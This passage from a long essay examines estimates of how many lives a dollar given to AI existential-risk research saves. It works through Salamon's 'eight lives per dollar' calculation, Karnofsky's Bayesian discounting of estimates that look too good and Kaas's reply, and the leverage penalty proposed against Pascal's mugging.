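Salamon had given her reasons for the second 80% in another talk at the same Summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She argued that a very capable AI would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most ways of rearranging us or our environment would kill us. Some people expect such an AI to keep humans as trading partners, but she thought it could probably design better ones. Others expect it to ignore us as we ignore ants, and she answered that humans have left less and less alone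 as they have learned more. She concluded that practically any AI not designed to spare us would probably destroy us, so 80% looks low if her argument is right. If the argument is wrong somewhere, it provides no particular reason to choose 80% over 20%.

Yudkowsky later reviewed the video of the calculation and found the first two figures suspiciously moderate, as if chosen unconsciously to sound reasonable. He thought humanity was more than 80% likely to build AI eventually, and that a 20% chance of surviving an AI without safeguards was high. But raising both figures to 100% would only increase the result from 7.7% to 12%.

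The 40% estimate has less support, since Salamon's remarks in her other talk fit 10% about as well. She called a controlled intelligence explosion a tall order and said that people would have to get it right the first time, but that they would need to design only one mind whose behaviour they could predict, just as an engineer needs only one bridge that stands up.

### From the field to the dollar

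Salamon multiplied the 7% by the seven billion people then alive, which gives about 490 million lives. She treated this as a lower limit because it did not count future generations.

She then derived the talk's best-known claim: "You can divide it up, per half day of time, something like 800 lives." She gave the same figure for every $100 of funding and showed it on a slide. When the Singularity Institute (2011) ran a fundraising drive, a reader discussing it online quoted the sentence from the transcript.

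Eight lives per dollar is 12.5 cents per life, close to the fourteen cents that Greaves and MacAskill estimated for early asteroid detection. Salamon's probability is so much larger that she reaches a similar figure counting only people alive today.

The two rates imply the total cost and working time she divided by. If 490 million lives come to eight per dollar, the work costs about $61 million. At 800 lives per half-day, it takes about 610,000 half-days, or roughly 1,200 years of one person's full-time work. The two totals agree if a year of work costs $50,000.

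This division spreads the whole field's effect, 490 million lives, equally over every dollar. The result is therefore the average effect of a dollar, but a donor needs to know the effect of one more dollar. In the all-or-nothing model described earlier, with $100 million of spending and a 50% chance of success, each dollar adds an average of five billionths to the probability of success, but the next dollar adds only about one billionth. If the same ratio applied here, the estimate would fall from eight lives per dollar to fewer than two.

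The next dollar might instead do more than the average one. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, also on LessWrong, argued that no organisation could yet afford to produce much research or change how AI researchers think, so diminishing returns were still far off. It estimated the effect of a dollar directly, multiplying the risk from AI by the share of researchers whom a hundred good papers would persuade to take safety seriously, then dividing by the cost of the papers. The result was a little over twenty lives per dollar, and its author was immediately suspicious of it.

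In this version, a donor can at least see what the money would buy. But the calculation still assumes that the hundredth paper is as persuasive as the first, and that the risk falls in proportion to the number of researchers persuaded.

### Contributing to a success and being necessary for it

Yudkowsky thought the 30% was arguably too low as well. He wrote that even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, their route to success would very probably have had something to do with MIRI, because twenty years earlier nobody could work on the problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, took a similar view in a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. In GiveWell's published notes (2011), Tallinn says the institute's main contribution was to point out the problem first.

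This is easy to believe given who spoke at the Summits. MIRI lists a 2006 talk by Bostrom on AI and existential risks, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg took part in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

However, an organisation can contribute to a success without being necessary for it. Suppose a student first reads about the danger on the institute's website in 2010 and solves the problem in 2040. If she would otherwise have read about it in a book in 2014 and solved the problem in 2042, the institute contributed to the solution but was necessary only if the danger arrives between 2040 and 2042. Whether an organisation was necessary therefore depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same work and on when the danger arrives.

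The probability that the institute contributes to saving the world can be very different from the probability that it averts a catastrophe. Salamon's figures give a 25.6% chance that we need safeguards and manage to build them. If 90% of those successes would trace back to the institute, it has a 23% chance of having contributed to saving the world. If only one in ten of the successes it contributed to would have failed without it, the probability that it averts a catastrophe is 2.3%.

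One of Yudkowsky's critics applied the objection to donors, arguing that the 7% would apply to a donation only if the donor had a 30% chance of having picked an organisation that would save humanity from otherwise certain extinction.

The effect of the whole field doesn't determine the effect of one institute either. Suppose the field consists of three groups and extra work never does harm. If success needs all three, each has the field's full averting probability of 7.7%, and the three figures add up to 23%. If any one group would have been enough, each has an averting probability of zero, although the three together still have an averting probability of 7.7%.

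Failures can trace back to an organisation too. If almost every later success is connected to MIRI, almost every later disaster may also be, since a careless developer could have become interested in AI at the same conferences.

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* raises a more specific worry about harm. It gives a 20% chance that intelligence turns out to be conceptually clean, the case the institute was preparing for, and a 60% chance that it turns out to be messy and hard to prove anything about. Salamon's 7% then applies only to the clean case, which reduces it to 1.4%. In the messy case, the institute might make things worse if it discouraged work on messy AI. Raising the risk in that case by 2.3 percentage points would cancel the entire benefit.

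Commenters replied that the two kinds of research could coexist, and that extra work on clean AI was worth more because most academics already worked on messy AI. But someone in the same discussion pointed out that hardly any of those academics were trying to make messy AI safe. The systems that companies have since built are large trained neural networks, which are the messy kind.

### The dispute over 1 in 2,000

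A critic claimed that the talk rested on a probability of only 1 in 2,000. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk's argument if the probability was no higher than that, because he doesn't take on long-term projects at such odds himself. He found no slide with that number, but he did find the 7%, which he compared to the odds at which sensible people start internet companies.

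Both numbers can be derived from the talk, but they measure different things. At eight lives per dollar, $440,000 saves about 3.5 million lives in expectation, which is 1 in 2,000 of seven billion. The critic may have reached the figure in some other way, but a small organisation that takes Salamon's rate literally would get odds of roughly that size. The 2011 fundraising drive aimed to raise $250,000, which at her rate would reduce the risk by 1 in 3,500.

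Yudkowsky argued that such small probabilities are not a problem if the effort as a whole has a decent chance of success, because when a large effort either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar is bound to account for only a tiny part of that chance. This works as a defence of giving a dollar to a promising field, but it doesn't establish whether the institute's own probability of averting a catastrophe was nearer to 7% or to 1 in 2,000.

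### Eight lives without the caveats

In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel, a regular critic of MIRI, included the claim in a list of quotations. His version, attributed to Salamon, was that each dollar donated to MIRI saves eight lives. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected that Kruel had left out her warnings. Another defender added that she had estimated the value of making AI turn out well, and that MIRI studied only one way of doing that.

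The second objection is fair, since her division gives a rate for a field. The first is weaker because she said the words, showed them on a slide and, according to The New Atlantis, ended by calling on people to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. Her listeners could reasonably have connected the words with the appeal. During the 2011 drive, one reader wrote that he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true. Another thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

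Others rejected the whole method. One critic accused her of inventing numbers and multiplying them to get a self-serving answer, and a commenter on LessWrong called statements like the second 80% "entirely devoid of content". The complaint about invented inputs is justified. But when a calculation is written out step by step, people who disagree can at least say which step they dispute, as Yudkowsky did.

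### Which input matters most

Halving any of the four probabilities halves the result, so the inputs differ only in how far each could plausibly move. The ranges here are invented, but they give an idea of the scale:

| Input | In the talk | Unfavourable value | Lives per dollar | Favourable value | Lives per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity builds AI | 80% | 40% | 4 | 100% | 10 |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 10% | 1 | 100% | 10 |
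| We manage safeguards | 40% | 4% | 0.8 | 80% | 16 |
| Current work is the reason | 30% | 1% | 0.3 | 90% | 24 |
| Total cost of the work (implied) | $61 million | $6.1 billion | 0.08 | $6.1 million | 80 |

Arguments about AI often focus on the first two inputs, but neither can raise Salamon's result by more than a quarter. The 30% step and the total cost could change it far more, and she gave the least support for them. Counting future people would make a bigger difference than any of these inputs. With the 700 trillion people needed for the fourteen-cent asteroid figure, her rate becomes 800,000 lives per dollar.

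Her remark that the bargain seemed robust has some merit. She allowed that the estimate might be ten times lower if AI arrived gradually, and thought the bargain would still be unprecedented. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, her figure would have to be 40,000 times too high before bed nets became the better buy, and no single unfavourable value in the table lowers it by nearly that much. With all five unfavourable values at once, however, saving a life costs about $60,000. Several of them could easily occur together, because a harder problem makes safeguards both less likely and more expensive.

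Muehlhauser thought the estimate was much less robust than Salamon had said, and she came to agree. The issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. She had also lowered her estimate of what a donation achieves, though she still thought it was high. Even someone who gives her original figure only a 1% chance of being right, and assumes that donations otherwise achieve nothing, gets a cost of $12.50 per life.

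## Holden Karnofsky's adjustment for estimates that look too good

A speculative charity still looks like a bargain after a high estimate of its value is multiplied by a small chance that the estimate is right, as in the $12.50 calculation. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued that this kind of discount is usually far too small. MIRI later paid for a reply, which used Salamon's figure as one of its examples.

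### Estimates as noisy measurements

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. To adjust for small numbers of reviews, the site BeerAdvocate gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same formula and average would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

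Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. He treated an estimate of a charity's value as a measurement with random error, and assumed that both the errors and the true values of charities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Write m for the value of the average charity, s₀ for the spread of true values around it, X for the estimate and s for the estimate's typical error, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. The adjusted value is

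(m / s₀² + X / s²) / (1 / s₀² + 1 / s²)

This is a weighted average of m and X that gives less weight to the less certain number. If we choose units so that the average charity scores 0 and the spread is 1, the formula simplifies to X / (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 then becomes 5 if its error s is 1, and about 0.1 if s is 10.

This matters even if the estimates are unbiased, because donors pick the highest ones. If 100 charities all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. This is called the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that Karnofsky's post doesn't mention the curse directly, and that Muehlhauser wrote an article on how to beat it.

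Karnofsky mainly argued against the idea that a charity is worth supporting even if the case for it is 99.99% likely to be wrong. If the claimed value is X, that reasoning values the charity at 0.0001X, which beats any alternative once X is large enough. Karnofsky instead considered an estimate so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, which he modelled as an error of X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). For a claimed value of one million, this gives about one millionth, compared with 100 under the reasoning he rejected.

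Karnofsky wasn't arguing against maximising expected value. Amodei, commenting on the post, took him to mean that expected value is fine as a goal but that explicit calculations of it are usually misleading in practice. Karnofsky also didn't want donors to run the formula. He thought his intuition drew on more information than he could write down, though he admitted that relying on it can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

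The result depends heavily on how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness. David Barry, another commenter, took a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, the typical cost is $260.

### What counts as independent evidence

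Karnofsky's second post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (GiveWell), examined back-of-the-envelope estimates whose error is always as large as the estimate. The adjusted value peaks at 0.5, when the estimate is 1. Above that, a higher estimate should lower our expectation of the true value.

Ord doubted that errors grow as fast as estimates do. Another commenter, Ron Noble, objected that with errors this large in both directions, a charity that looks like the best ever also has a high chance of being the worst ever. Karnofsky answered that the curve matched his own reactions, since he would have suspected a mistake if his calculation for bed nets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved. Halving the assumed error raises the adjusted value of an estimate of 10 from 0.1 to only 0.4, so Ord's doubt changes the numbers more than the general shape of the curve.

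More evidence helps if it is independent. With K independent estimates that all equal X and all have an error of X, the adjusted value is KX / (K + X²). For estimates of 10, that gives:

| Independent estimates | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 |

Karnofsky thought that different cost-effectiveness calculations are usually far from independent, because they tend to share data, assumptions and simplifications. Shared errors limit how much repeated estimates can raise the adjusted value. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates of 10 gives an adjusted value of only 0.2. So he recommended looking at a charity from different angles, and especially checking the parts of its story that might be false.

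Asking ten supporters of a research organisation to fill in Salamon's four percentages therefore achieves little. It would be more useful to ask outside specialists whether the theory is sound, check whether developers use the results, and find out what the staff would otherwise have been doing. Each check tests a different part of the estimate and could lower it.

### Adjusting an averting probability

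Karnofsky measured charities in standard deviations, so his formula doesn't directly cover a claimed 10% chance of averting a catastrophe. One way to adapt it is to apply it to the logarithm of the probability. The "true" probability is then the one a very careful person would reach from all the available evidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that comparable organisations typically have an averting probability of 1 in 10,000, and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. An organisation estimates its own probability at 10%. The adjusted figure depends on how rough that estimate is:

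| Typical error of the 10% estimate | Middle of the adjusted range | Average of the adjusted range |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Factor of 100 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

A donor should use the last column, because expected value depends on the average. The average is higher than the median because there is some chance that the organisation is exceptional.

With these inputs, the adjustment cuts the estimate by a factor of about 2 to 30. This is a large correction, but it doesn't make a modest probability small enough for a Pascal's mugging. Starting at one in a million instead would lower the middle row's average to about 0.1%. Karnofsky didn't give a number, but he wrote in the comments on the second GiveWell post that his prior would substantially reduce claims such as a "1% chance of saving the world". In his experience, people could have calculated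 enormous value for many actions, few of which worked out.

### The 2012 review of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky said on the GiveWell blog in 2011 that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his full reasons in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Little of that review depends on the Bayesian adjustment, because most of it is specific criticism of the institute's plan and record.

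The institute wanted to work out how to build "Friendly" AI, its term for a very powerful AI whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built one, believed it had an airtight argument that the AI was safe, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

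He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out a plan and shows it to the user, who decides whether to follow it, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the plan itself. He expected that advanced AI could work as a tool too, and that people could then use it to study how to make agents safe.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He didn't multiply his two figures, but if we treat them as successive conditions, the institute's main route to averting a catastrophe has less than a 1% chance of working, even if it builds the AI.

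Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk. He thought the institute was more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to avert one. The Bayesian adjustment alone could not lead to that conclusion, because it only pulls a high estimate down towards the average.

The review also criticised the organisation for weak arguments, few impressive endorsements, little effort to test itself against objective goals, and an unsupported belief in its own superior rationality. The organisation had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Karnofsky warned that donors tend to judge a new group by the organisations they have heard of, which makes their prior too favourable because those organisations are mostly the effective ones.

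Some supporters answered that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this for the reasons given in his 2011 posts, and noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. He still considered reducing existential risk a promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund for future use instead of giving it to the only group they knew of.

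### How the institute answered

Muehlhauser read a draft of the review and largely agreed with its criticism of the organisation. In a comment on the review, he listed changes made since September 2011, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a proper donor database, and several people checking the bank accounts. He said the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level" of competence, and that many of the steps came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. These admissions make his account of the past quite credible, but the improvements are only weak evidence about the institute's chance of averting a catastrophe.

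Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), arguing that tools have hidden dangers too and that people would need AI safety experts whichever design they chose. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Companies now sell AI agents, which supports Muehlhauser's point about incentives. But they develop them largely through testing and feedback, as Karnofsky expected, rather than by proving in advance that a set of goals is safe.

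The institute also said that Karnofsky had understood its mission too narrowly. It wanted to bring together experts who could work on any approach to AI risk, so its value didn't depend on one scenario. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened some of his objections, but thought it raised the standard the institute had to meet. Donors can check whether a group with a narrow aim delivers the specific results it promises, but with a broad aim they have to rely much more on the general quality of the team. In terms of his model, the broader aim removed some unlikely assumptions but increased the error in any estimate of the institute's impact.

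### The 2013 reply: double counting and extreme priors

In the reply that MIRI funded, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), Steven Kaas accepted that estimates are noisy but disputed how much difference this makes.

One of his objections is that the adjustment can count the same prior twice. Suppose Alice's raw data suggest a value of 10 with an error of 1. She knows that most charities are near 0, so she combines that prior with her data and reports 5. If Bob shares her prior, he should also believe 5. But if he mistakes her 5 for raw data and adjusts it again, he gets 2.5. Even an estimator who never does a formal adjustment may have partly included the prior by dropping lines of reasoning that seemed too good to be true.

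It is hard to say how much of this applies to Salamon's four guesses. If Yudkowsky was right that some of them were unconsciously moderate, those already include some adjustment. Kaas wrote that the choice of prior mattered more than double counting, and that an intuitive adjustment might well be better than none.

Under Karnofsky's normal prior, a true value of 10 is only about 10⁻²² (e⁻⁵⁰) times as probable as a true value of 0. Overcoming that takes about 72 bits of evidence, but an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 provides less than one bit, since it favours a true value of 10 over 0 by only 1.65 to 1. The estimate has almost no effect because the prior had nearly ruled out the claim.

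The milder example, in which an error of 1 reduces an estimate of 10 to 5, is also odd, because under Karnofsky's assumptions fewer than one in a trillion charities should have an estimate that high. Anyone who saw one should suspect that the assumptions were wrong.

Carl Shulman had made a similar criticism in the comments on the second GiveWell post. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich countries. If charities' cost-effectiveness followed a normal distribution, such a gap would be practically impossible, and no evidence could convince us that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than usual. Shulman also derived a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a long future, some charities that protect it must be enormously valuable. Under a normal prior, no charity is that valuable, so humanity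 must be doomed. He thought it absurd that intuitions about charities could prove this.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved. He had used one to keep the mathematics simple, and thought a normal distribution over the logarithm of lives saved was defensible. Kaas replied, following a point by Guy Srinivasan, that donors care about the average number of lives saved, not the average of its logarithm. The last two columns of the table for the 10% estimate differ for this reason, and the gap is largest for the roughest estimates.

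### All-or-nothing bets and power laws

Kaas then asked what happens without a normal prior. In his simplest model, a charity achieves either its estimated value or nothing. He used rounded costs of $1,000 per life for international aid and, from Salamon's talk, ten cents per life for AI research. Even if future generations count for nothing, aid is then the better choice only if the AI estimate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas guessed that Salamon's estimate was too optimistic, but not by a factor of 10,000.

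This is the kind of discount Karnofsky had warned against, so the disagreement is about whether the chance of being right should shrink as the claim grows. It clearly should for a mugger who can name any number he likes. But the probability of averting a catastrophe can't exceed 100%, so Salamon's 7% could be at most about 14 times as high. Her cost per life is less constrained because it also depends on the total cost of the work.

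The all-or-nothing model also leaves out the possibility of harm. Kaas acknowledged that donors would have to check for this, and mentioned that Karnofsky thought extra money for MIRI would do harm.

Kaas's other model uses a power law, under which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Let X be the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10. The probability that a charity saves at least X is

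(10 / X)^α

where α controls how quickly large values become rare. Kaas set α at 1.5. An aid charity that claims to save 1,000 lives per million dollars then has a prior of one in a thousand. An existential risk charity that claims 100,000 has a prior of one in a million.

The second claim is 100 times larger and 1,000 times less probable, so it needs evidence ten times as strong, or a little over three more bits, to be equally attractive. In general, a claim k times larger needs evidence k^(α − 1) times as strong. For a claim 100 times larger, that factor is 1.6 if α is 1.1, and 10,000 if α is 3. With Karnofsky's normal prior, a claim of 10 needs evidence more than 10²⁰ times as strong as a claim of 1 does.

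Kaas gave several reasons not to be intimidated by a prior of one in a million. Most of the million charities are obviously not trying to do anything on that scale, so knowing a charity's purpose provides a lot of evidence. A donor also doesn't need to find the single best charity, only to narrow the million to a list of 100. If one charity on that list saves 100,000 lives per million dollars, the list averages at least 1,000, which is as good as the aid charity.

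But after we exclude the animal shelters and local theatres, we are left with other groups that claim to be changing the fate of the world. Karnofsky thought that such claims had a poor record. Kaas answered that a few failures prove little if each group had only a 10% chance of visible success. He is right about a few, since five such groups would all fail 59% of the time, and five failures therefore count against the 10% figure by only 1.7 to 1. It would take 44 failures to reach 100 to 1. Neither compiled a list of such groups, which would have been the most direct test of the prior.

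If α is 1 or less, the prior expected value of a charity is infinite, and Pascal's mugging returns. Karnofsky rejected such priors for this reason. Kaas thought that a prior should come from a model of the world, and that disliking a prior's consequences is not enough reason to replace it. The leverage penalty is one attempt to provide such a model.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied that he agreed with Kaas's title. He said that the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor makes it a good choice, and that his adjustment defeated only charities that relied on the size of the stakes without a strong case that they could make a difference. Kaas conceded in the comments that Karnofsky had never made a broader claim, although many readers probably thought he had.

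Karnofsky also denied that a tiny prior makes a belief impossible to change. If someone promises to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, we give almost every number a minuscule probability, yet we believe them when they announce the result. This is a fair reply to the complaint that small priors are unreasonable in themselves. But it doesn't defend the normal model, because the announcement is extremely strong evidence, unlike a rough estimate.

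Karnofsky's more important reply was that the prior describes how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested counting all the indirect effects of saving a life, such as faster economic development or a lower risk of extinction. If ordinary charity also has a small chance of changing the long-term future, existential risk charities have less of an advantage over it, and a narrow prior no longer implies that humanity is doomed.

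Kaas had already tried to estimate one such effect. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the settlement of space by a month, so saving one of its inhabitants brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. On his figures, a $1 million existential risk project would do as much good as $1 million of aid if it had a one in millions of billions chance of preventing a disaster. Speeding up progress is therefore far too weak an effect to support Karnofsky's reply. Aid might also change the risk of extinction itself, which could matter much more, but nobody in the exchange estimated that effect or showed that it was beneficial.

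Both sides thus rejected the argument from a tiny chance but accepted that a good enough case could justify supporting an existential risk charity. They still disagreed about how strong the case had to be and whether MIRI had made it. The formula can't settle this because its result depends on the spread of the prior and the error of the estimate, and neither side had measured them. Karnofsky's specific criticisms in 2012, which Kaas didn't try to answer, were a better reason to doubt MIRI than his general model was.

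### Later changes of mind

In a conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks in general, not only existential ones. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had originally guessed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned about AI risk, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one. He dropped this view after getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they responded to the arguments about risk.

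By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and Karnofsky called the cause an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The foundation judged causes by how important and neglected they were and how tractable they seemed.

Karnofsky also wrote, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, that his views on the relative importance of metrics and feedback loops had changed fairly dramatically. The lack of feedback loops had been one of his main complaints about the institute in 2012. His new view of AI raises the first probability in an organisation's chain, that the danger is real, but an estimate of what a particular group can do about it may be as rough as before.

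## How much evidence it takes to believe in vast influence

Karnofsky based his prior on experience with charities. The economist Robin Hanson proposed basing one on how many people can be important at once. If one person in a village of a thousand decides what happens to everyone else, a randomly chosen villager has a one in a thousand chance of being that person. The more people somebody is supposed to affect, the fewer people can be in that position, so the prior should fall in proportion, a reduction known as the leverage penalty.

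The rule allows for shared responsibility. Suppose that at most ten people share responsibility for any decision, and that at most ten decisions settle any one person's fate. Then at most 100 people are responsible for each person's fate, so a population of N people contains at most 100N pairs of a person and someone responsible for their fate. Anyone who decides the fate of X people accounts for X of those pairs. At most 100N/X people can therefore be that influential, and the prior is at most 100/X.

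In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) wanted the prior probability of a hypothesis to fall with the number of people affected, as an answer to Pascal's mugging. A standard prior only halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. But huge numbers can have very short descriptions. A googolplex, for example, is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeroes. Under the standard prior, naming such a number barely lowers the probability of the mugger's claim.

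At that scale, the penalty sets a prior of one in a googolplex. Overcoming it takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than anyone could absorb in a lifetime. Somebody who followed the rule strictly, whom Yudkowsky calls a Pascal's Muggle, would go on disbelieving the mugger even after he tore open the sky. They would also have to reject a well-tested theory of dark energy if it meant that our descendants could create a googolplex people. The numbers relevant to real organisations are much smaller.

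### 226 bits, and then 23 more

Yudkowsky starts with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the galaxies we could reach, and very loosely assumes that they could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, for at most a century or so each. If these early humans decide what happens to all the later life, and we allow for ten decisions per fate as before, the prior probability of being one of them is

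10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

Overcoming a prior of about one in 10⁶⁸ takes about 226 bits of evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior about that low, yet people who see the cards dealt face up believe the order they see. Yudkowsky argues that ordinary experience overcomes the prior against vast influence just as easily. Our eyes send us around a million bits per second, and if we take things at face value, hardly anyone except an early human would ever see the room we are sitting in.

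A person who works for or donates to a research organisation may also be claiming, for example, to be one of perhaps 10⁴ people who make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. Being one of 10⁴ among 10¹¹ humans adds a factor of 10⁷, or about 23 bits. The whole claim therefore needs about 249 bits, of which 226 are for being an early human at all. People who find the claim absurd because the future is so large are mostly objecting to the idea that they are early humans, which they already believe.

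This is a strong reply to anyone who cites 10⁻⁶⁸ against an organisation, but it has two gaps. An early human would see the same room if humanity died out next century, so the room is no evidence that a vast future exists for us to influence. It may even be evidence against one, because early humans are a large share of all the people who ever live if the future is short, but only about one in 10⁶⁹ if life lasts 10⁸⁰ centuries. Philosophers call this the Doomsday argument, and some cancel it with the "self-indication assumption", which treats our existence as evidence for worlds with more people. Yudkowsky admitted that he was worried about what his proposal implied for such puzzles.

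The other gap is in the last 23 bits. Yudkowsky says that the experience of donating to an existential risk charity is enough to identify someone as one of the 10⁴. But that experience shows only that they donated, not that the project will succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people in history contribute to projects meant to save the world, and 10⁴ of them contribute to one that does. The experience of donating then provides about 13 of the 23 bits. The other 10 have to come from evidence that this project will work, which people argue about.

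### How error limits evidence

In an online discussion, Yudkowsky said that believing one could affect 10⁵⁰ lives takes "just" 166 bits of evidence. A critic replied that 166 completely independent bits is a lot for a novel argument.

The critic is right that there is a limit. Suppose that evidence of a certain kind turns up with probability ε even when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/ε, so

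posterior odds ≤ prior odds / ε

If the evidence misleads us once in a million times, it can raise a prior of 10⁻⁷ to odds of about 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9%. No amount of detail in the evidence can raise it further unless the detail also makes a mistake less likely. Here is the highest possible posterior for three priors:

| Prior | Misleads once in 100 | Misleads once in 10,000 | Misleads once in a million |
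|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10⁻⁶⁸ | 10⁻⁶⁶ | 10⁻⁶⁴ | 10⁻⁶² |

An error rate of one in a million is a very optimistic assumption for a new argument about the distant future. If even one in a hundred false conclusions of this type has a persuasive argument for it, such an argument provides less than seven bits of evidence.

The evidence is limited by the probability of a mistake that leads to this specific conclusion. That is why we can believe that cards were dealt in a particular order, even though people misread cards far more often than once in 10⁶⁸ deals. A misreading could produce any of a vast number of wrong sequences, so it almost never produces one given sequence.

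MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, compares a random-looking deal of cards with one in perfect order. Both are equally improbable if somebody shuffled the pack, but the obvious explanation for perfect order is that nobody did. He calls claims like "this perfectly ordered pack was shuffled" "fishy". The belief that one's own work could decide the future is fishy too, because people can reach it by mistake in ordinary ways. We notice what is happening around us more easily than what will matter in a thousand years, and people who want the world to take a danger seriously are tempted to overstate it.

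### Doubting the prior as well

Yudkowsky replied to the critic that doubt has to apply to both sides of the calculation. If human judgement is too unreliable to support a likelihood ratio of 10⁵⁰, it is also too unreliable to support a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰. People who accept the tiny prior without question and then cite overconfidence to dismiss all the evidence can never change their minds.

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the leverage penalty is the wrong rule, and that the right rule would give a prior of 1%. The overall prior is then at least one in 100,000, however small a prior the penalty gives. Evidence that misleads once in a million times could raise it to 91%, and evidence that misleads once in a hundred times could raise it to 0.1%. Doubting the penalty therefore makes it possible for evidence to overcome the low prior, but reaching 5% or 10% still takes good evidence.

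The same reasoning can't make every improbable claim credible. Yudkowsky points out that the probabilities of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so we can't give each of them a one in a thousand chance just because we feel we could be wrong. He would reconsider a tiny prior if he saw strong evidence, but not if he only imagined it. For example, if he had given a claim odds of a quadrillion to one against and then saw evidence of a billion to one in its favour, he would conclude that those odds were probably a mistake.

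He also thought that critics who take the penalty seriously may not like its implications. A later civilisation might run many detailed simulations of its past, in which case most people who seem to be early humans are simulated and have much less influence. In that online discussion he argued that, under the penalty, moderate evidence for an existential risk charity would mostly raise the probability that we are simulated. The critic would come to doubt that we live in the original world, but would have no particular reason to doubt the charity's plan.

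*Pascal's Muggle*, by contrast, says that the penalty doesn't force anyone to believe in simulations when the stakes are only 10⁸⁰. Even if there are 10²⁰ simulations of each early human's experience for every original, dividing 10⁸⁰ by 10²⁰ still leaves stakes of 10⁶⁰. MacAskill also discusses simulations in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of his argument, but he would sooner conclude that some of the arguments for our importance are weak. It seems better to consider that explanation first, since weak arguments are common and we have no confirmed case of a simulated civilisation.

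The penalty also makes the size of the future matter much less. If the prior probability of affecting N lives is one in N, and the evidence favours the claim by a million to one, multiplying these by N gives an expected benefit of about a million lives, whether N is 10⁵⁰ or a googolplex. This seems sensible for the mugger, who gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky still found it slightly suspicious, and he thought applying it to real charities was probably a bad idea, because nearly all of the improbability again comes from being an early human. He called the general problem "wide-open".

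### Matthews and the missing zeroes

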